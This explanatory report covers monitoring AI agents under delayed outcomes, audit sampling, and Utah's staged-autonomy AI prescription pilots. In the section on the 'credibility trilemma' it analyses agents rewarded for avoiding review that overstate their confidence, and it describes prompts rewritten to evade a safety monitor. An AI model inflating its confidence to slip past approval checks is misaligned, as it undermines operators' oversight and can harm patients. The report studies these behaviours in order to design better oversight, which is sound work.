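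El Halabi and Brandt also simulated sudden, one-off shifts. Longer delays made the resulting drop in coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) deeper but not always longer. After the largest shift in the average, coverage took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. They chose the best step size for each delay after seeing the results, and used larger steps for the longest delays. An operator has to choose before she knows whether a sudden shift is coming. If her records show that bad spells usually fade within 10 days and outcomes take 60, small steps are the better choice, since large ones would mostly react to problems that are over.

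### Too few people to follow every case

So far, every outcome eventually reached the operator, but following a case until its outcome is known can take staff time, as when a hospital keeps in touch with patients. Wang and Simeone therefore limit how many pending cases staff can follow at once. Suppose the limit is 4 and outcomes can take up to 150 rounds. If the staff always follow the four newest cases, they see only outcomes that arrive almost immediately. Wang and Simeone instead pick cases at random and follow each until its outcome arrives. To stay within the limit on average, the staff can follow at most 2.7% of cases, so each outcome has to count at least 37 times.

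One of the test tasks was marking tumors in medical images. Outcomes took 32 rounds on average, and the model was supposed to miss at most 10% of the tumor area. Following the newest cases reached this target only with a limit of 8 or more. Random selection came close with smaller limits, though more slowly, and with a limit of 32 a version that used the known distribution of delays did as well as following every case.

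The necessary limit grows slowly. With 100,000 rounds and delays of up to 100, following every case would take 101 places. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the gap between the average error and the target is 32 times as large with one place as with no limit, but only 2.4 times as large with seven. The simplest design, which follows each chosen case for as long as necessary, also worked when long delays came in clusters, whereas the error rose to nearly twice the target under a design that assumed independent delays. The simplest design is therefore the better choice for an operator whose complaints arrive in bursts.

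In other systems, the operator must give up a prediction to learn an outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that, in each round, either outputs a set of possible answers or asks for the correct one. It never learns whether its predictions were right. Over T rounds, the method asks at random in a share T^(−1/3) of them, which is 5% of 8,000 rounds and 1% of a million. Each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have done in that round, and the method gradually favors the better ones.

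Skalse and colleagues tested this on a safety monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into 14 categories, one safe and 13 risky. The monitor's top category was right for 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of prompts rewritten to evade it. The method used about 5% of the labels, and it needed somewhat larger sets to include the right category as often as adaptive conformal inference, which used every label. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. With 32 candidate thresholds and 8,584 prompts, it allows coverage to fall as much as 23 percentage points below the chosen setting, and reducing that gap to 5 points would require more than 800,000 prompts. The guarantee also assumes that the prompts are fixed in advance, but a real attacker can change tactics after seeing how the monitor responds.

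In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, Tu and Giesecke (2026) prove that the recorded data cannot determine coverage in rounds without outcomes, which is why random selection matters. Their long-run guarantee assumes that outcomes go missing completely at random. In their method, as in similar ones, the level doesn't change while no outcomes arrive. They also use outcomes from related series, such as US share prices when forecasting Tokyo's, and give more weight to series with a similar history. This helped most when direct feedback was scarce. The operator of an invoice agent could use outcomes from a similar agent whose errors surface faster, but she would have to assume that the two agents are alike, which the data can't establish either.

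### Errors before the first outcome

All these delays are measured in decisions, not days. If an agent makes 100 decisions a day and outcomes arrive after 30 days, the delay is 3,000 decisions. Even with a single threshold and a step of 0.02, the bound guarantees an average within one point of the target only after 305,000 decisions, which would take more than eight years.

No rule of this kind can react during the first 30 days. Suppose the agent gets 25% of those 3,000 decisions wrong. The threshold then rises, and the agent gets 5% of the next 9,000 wrong. Over the four months, it has made 1,200 errors in 12,000 decisions, which meets the 10% target but doesn't help the suppliers whose payments went wrong in the first month. The only protection against early errors is to restrict what the agent may do before outcomes arrive, for example by granting autonomy in stages.

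A smaller step makes the threshold steadier, but the agent then takes longer to become cautious enough after a real decline. In the example, raising the threshold from 90% to 100% takes at least six errors with a step of 0.02 and more than fifty with a step of 0.002.

### When overstating confidence pays

The methods above treat the agent's confidence as given, but approval rules can change what the agent reports. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyze an agent whose reward has two parts: a proper score for its stated confidence, and a bonus for each action that it gets to take without being stopped. If it states r when its true chance of success is p, it loses (r − p)² on the Brier score. If a bonus is worth B on the same scale, overstating pays whenever

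B > (threshold − p)².

With a threshold of 90% and a bonus of 0.04, an agent with an 80% chance of success loses 0.01 by stating 90% but gains the 0.04 bonus. At 65%, it would lose 0.0625 by stating 90%, which is more than the bonus, so it does better to report honestly. The agent therefore states 90% whenever its true chance is between 70% and 90%. Training on the combined reward can favor these inflated reports even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

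The trilemma is that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, state its true chance of success, and get approval. It can manage any two, by asking permission when unsure, overstating its confidence, or switching to safer but less useful actions. This follows almost directly from the main condition, that some of the most useful actions have a true chance of success below the threshold. If the agent is honest about those, the operator stops it. The result about incentives is more informative. It also requires that the agent's reward depends on approval and that the agent knows its chance of success better than the operator does.

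The result also requires the stated probability to be right for each individual decision, which is stricter than the usual definition of calibration. Under the usual definition, the uninformative forecast of 88.5% for every invoice would satisfy all three requirements if the threshold were 85%, because the agent could make every payment alone.

An operator who knows the size of the bonus can allow for it. In the example, a 90% threshold works as a 70% requirement, which is fine if she wants 70%. If she wants a true 90% and the bonus is 0.0025, she should set the threshold at 95%. If the bonus is above 0.01, no threshold can secure a true 90%, because even the penalty for claiming 100% is too small to deter the agent. Lovén and colleagues prove that a threshold set this way is the operator's best rule as long as the bonus is small enough and the same for every task.

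Otherwise she has to detect the inflation from outcomes, and the number she needs grows with the inverse square of the inflation's size. Telling a true 85% from a stated 90% takes about 470 outcomes, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. Telling 87.5% from 90% takes about 1,700, and all of them may arrive late.

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on language models by generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The results matched all five predictions, and the same pattern appeared in two other model families. The experiments show what selection for such a reward favors, but not how strongly any agent now in use is rewarded for avoiding review.

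One proposed remedy for exaggerated confidence is to commit the agent to honest reports and pass tasks below the threshold to someone more capable, which requires a way to enforce the commitment. Another is to have a separate critic model state the confidence and reward it only for accurately predicting the agent's chances of success. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the critic needs the same information as the agent. It also has to be accurate near the threshold, where even a small error can let through an action that the operator should have stopped.

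## Utah's prescription pilots: granting autonomy in stages

Utah is granting autonomy in stages to AI systems that prescribe drugs. The state waives some of its licensing rules for a company's AI, and physicians check its decisions less closely as evidence builds up. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, argues that the idea deserves careful analysis because many patients struggle to see a physician and renewals by email are unpaid work for prescribers.

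### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label. The AI compares the label with a national record of dispensed drugs and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

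The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals, each month |

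Two press accounts differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes reviewing a 10% sample of renewals in phase two, but the agreement requires a review of every renewal in that phase. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* puts the first phase at 250 renewals for each drug class, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients in total.

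Utah now advances each medication group separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the approval of the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is better than pooling the count across groups. If 250 harmless renewals were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have only 25, and its true rate of harm could still be as high as 11%. However, the new rule counts prescriptions, and one patient may renew several. Those renewals share the same medical history, so they provide less evidence than the same number from different patients.

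The agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one. Its first term ran to October 2026, and the state has to decide whether to continue it.

### Nolla's acne pilot

Nolla Health's AI goes further by issuing first prescriptions. It can choose only among preapproved skin treatments for adults with non-severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for 100 patients. The second stage covers 500 patients, and the AI prescribes alone while a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The pilot was just starting in October 2026 and is due to end on October 5, 2027.

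The state's own description of such pilots differs in its details. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases and never have missed a hard stop (a rule that blocks a prescription outright, for example during pregnancy). In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month. Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations.

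### The first five months of renewals

Utah published Doctronic's early results as percentages. Per 1,000 requests, they come to:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agrees | 655 |
| | First wants more information, second would renew | 43 |
| | Neither would renew without more information | 22 |
| Pass to a physician (280) | Appropriate | 193 |
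| | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The 97% is a lenient measure because the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so her review could only raise the total. In 6% of the recommended renewals, the first physician had doubts and the second had none. If the second had reviewed every case and been equally strict, she would probably have questioned another 6% that the first approved, leaving only 85% approved by both.

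On the same assumption, the two physicians would agree with each other in 88% of cases, about as often as the first agreed with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, likewise reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. The definition matters because Doctronic would meet the 95% minimum for acne prescriptions with 97% but miss it with 91% or 85%.

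The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate.

### Objections from physicians

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after launch. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

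The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a physician still reviewed every renewal, and that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The physician review answers the worry about patients in phase one. The power to change or cancel the pilot is a weaker argument, because the agreement doesn't specify what result would miss a benchmark.

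In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) objected to the later phases. It argued that agreement with physicians does not by itself establish safety, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which would raise the agreement rate without improving the AI.

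The state has set up a joint working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It has not adopted the college's demand for independent proof as a condition for autonomy.

### Agreement as a proxy outcome

A physician's agreement is only a proxy for whether the renewal helps or harms the patient. It is useful because it arrives within days, but it is valid only if it predicts the final outcome and that relationship stays the same when the agent or its working conditions change.

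Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 renewals, and harm would result from 1% of those that physicians approve and 10% of those they question. With 91% approval, about 18 patients would be harmed if the AI issued every renewal alone. A new version that raised approval to 95% would reduce that number to about 15 if the two harm rates stayed the same. But the new version might raise approval by asking patients fewer questions, which would give physicians less to object to. If the harm rate among approved renewals then rose to 2%, 24 patients would be harmed, even though physicians approved more renewals.

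This is a real risk because the physicians judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a dispensing record leaves out, including blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and recent hospital stays. If a patient taking metformin for diabetes has failing kidneys and doesn't know it, the AI and the physician can both wrongly approve the renewal, and their agreement won't reveal the shared error, as with the coma specialists.

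Measuring agreement also doesn't capture harm that follows a refusal that looks correct. If the AI sends a request to a physician, the patient may run out of medicine while she waits. Other harms develop slowly, such as bone loss from long-term prednisone.

Outcomes from phase one don't fill all these gaps. A physician holds back the renewals she questions, so nobody learns whether they would have caused harm. A clean record in that phase is evidence about the AI and the physician together. In the example, the questioned renewals would account for half the harm once the AI acted alone.

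The state could test whether a physician's agreement with the AI is a good proxy for a sound decision. The memorandum recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their health records. For patients who agree, a physician could judge each renewal first from the AI's information and then from the full record. If the full record exposed a problem in 10 of 200 renewals that the physician had first approved, at least 5% of the approved renewals in that group would be bad decisions that agreement had missed. Patients who share their records may differ from those who don't, so that figure might not apply to everyone.

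To measure automation bias, the state could mix deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviewers' work before anything reaches a pharmacy. If reviewers caught only 80% of them, a 9% rate of justified objections would suggest that about 11% of renewals deserved an objection.

### Counting matured cases

Even if real outcomes showed no harm in 250 renewals, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If each renewal has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in 250 renewals is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of harmless cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

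The calculation assumes that any harm would already have come to light. Suppose instead that harms take 60 days on average to appear, with the exponential delays of the advertising model, and that the 250 renewals are spread evenly over the last 30 days. A harm from a 30-day-old renewal has had a 39% chance to appear, and one from yesterday less than 2%. The average over all 250 is

1 − (60/30) × (1 − e^(−30/60)) = 21%.

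The renewals therefore count as 0.21 × 250, or about 53 matured cases, and the bound is 3/53, or 5.6%. The state could improve it simply by waiting:

| Days since the last of the 250 renewals | Matured cases | Upper bound if no harm has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 5.6% |
| 30 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 60 | 178 | 1.7% |
| 120 | 223 | 1.3% |
| 180 | 240 | 1.2% |

A rule that counts only prescriptions does not reflect this difference. If 250 patients renewed on the same day, a pilot could reach its required number of prescriptions by the next morning with about four matured cases.

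Unreported harm further reduces the effective number of cases. Doctronic has to report the adverse outcomes it learns of, but a patient who faints at home may never connect this with her prescription. If only half of all harms reach the company, the 53 cases provide only as much evidence as 27 fully reported ones, and the bound rises to 11%.

Scheduled checks would help with both problems. The memorandum proposes a physician visit at about day 90 for patients on certain blood thinners, with current blood tests on file, and at day 60 for patients on long-term prednisone. When a patient attends, the physician observes the outcomes they test for, so the analyst doesn't have to treat silence as success or guess how long those outcomes take to appear. Patients who don't attend still need follow-up, because they may be the ones who were harmed.

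### How many decisions to audit

Once the AI works alone, physicians have to notice if it gets worse. Suppose the share of its decisions they judge correct falls from the usual 95% to 90%. They would need to audit about 150 cases to detect the change. If they set an alarm at 13 or more errors in that sample, they would catch the decline about 75% of the time. When performance hadn't changed, they would get a false alarm about 4% of the time.

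At a 10% sampling rate, it takes 1,500 decisions to collect 150 audits, and 75 more of those decisions than usual would be wrong. At the 5% rate that Doctronic's agreement also permits, it takes 3,000 decisions, with 150 extra errors. A pilot with 400 renewals a month would need almost four months to collect 150 audits at 10% and seven and a half months at 5%. In phase two, when every renewal is reviewed, it would need 11 days.

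The number of audits matters much more than the percentage. An operator could therefore audit a fixed number, such as 150 a month, and review every decision in months with fewer than that. The audited cases have to be chosen at random and should include requests the AI refused to renew. A decline in performance in one small drug group would still be easy to miss, since a group with 4% of renewals would contribute about six of the 150 audits.

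These audits measure physicians' opinions, so they can quickly reveal careless questions or a missed drug interaction. Harms that physicians don't recognize in the record will take just as long to appear as they would without the audits.

### When to move forward or back

An operator can turn this into a rule for relaxing review. She first chooses the highest rate of harm she would accept, based on the harm's severity and how often it follows ordinary renewals by physicians. She then counts matured cases by adding up, over all cases, the probability that a harm would have appeared and reached her by now. With a limit of 1%, she needs 300 matured cases if she has seen no harm, about 475 if she has seen one and about 630 if she has seen two. At ten renewals a day and an average delay of 60 days, with every harm eventually reported, a record with no harm would reach 300 matured cases on day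 72, after 720 renewals.

She should also apply a margin of error to the agreement rate. To show with 95% confidence that physicians agree with at least 95% of an agent's decisions, they can disagree with no more than 6 in a sample of 250, an observed agreement rate of 97.6%. She should run both tests on the kind of cases the agent will handle alone, and repeat them before each further reduction in review.

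The count applies only to the version of the agent that made the decisions. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals after physicians called some escalations overly cautious. Those extra approvals would be new decisions whose outcomes had not yet had time to appear. The operator can run the new version on old requests, keep the evidence from cases where it makes the same decision for the same reasons, and return the other cases to full review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state is not rushing to reduce overcaution.

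Withdrawing autonomy should take less evidence than granting it, because granting too much may injure patients, while withdrawing it by mistake leads to some extra reviews and delays. Under the state's rules for pilots like Nolla's, a severe adverse event pauses autonomous prescribing and returns every decision to a physician. Some patients fall ill whoever prescribes, so the AI may not have caused the event, but the pause gives investigators time to find out.

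The audit alarm should have the same effect, without waiting for confirmed harm. Eight such samples a year would give a sound agent about a 27% chance of at least one false alarm, which is acceptable if a quick investigation can restore its autonomy. The operator should also return to full review if audits stop, if a new kind of patient starts to arrive, or if physicians' approval no longer predicts good outcomes. After a confirmed decline, the operator should use newly matured cases to decide whether to restore autonomy, since the old ones reflect the agent's performance before it got worse.
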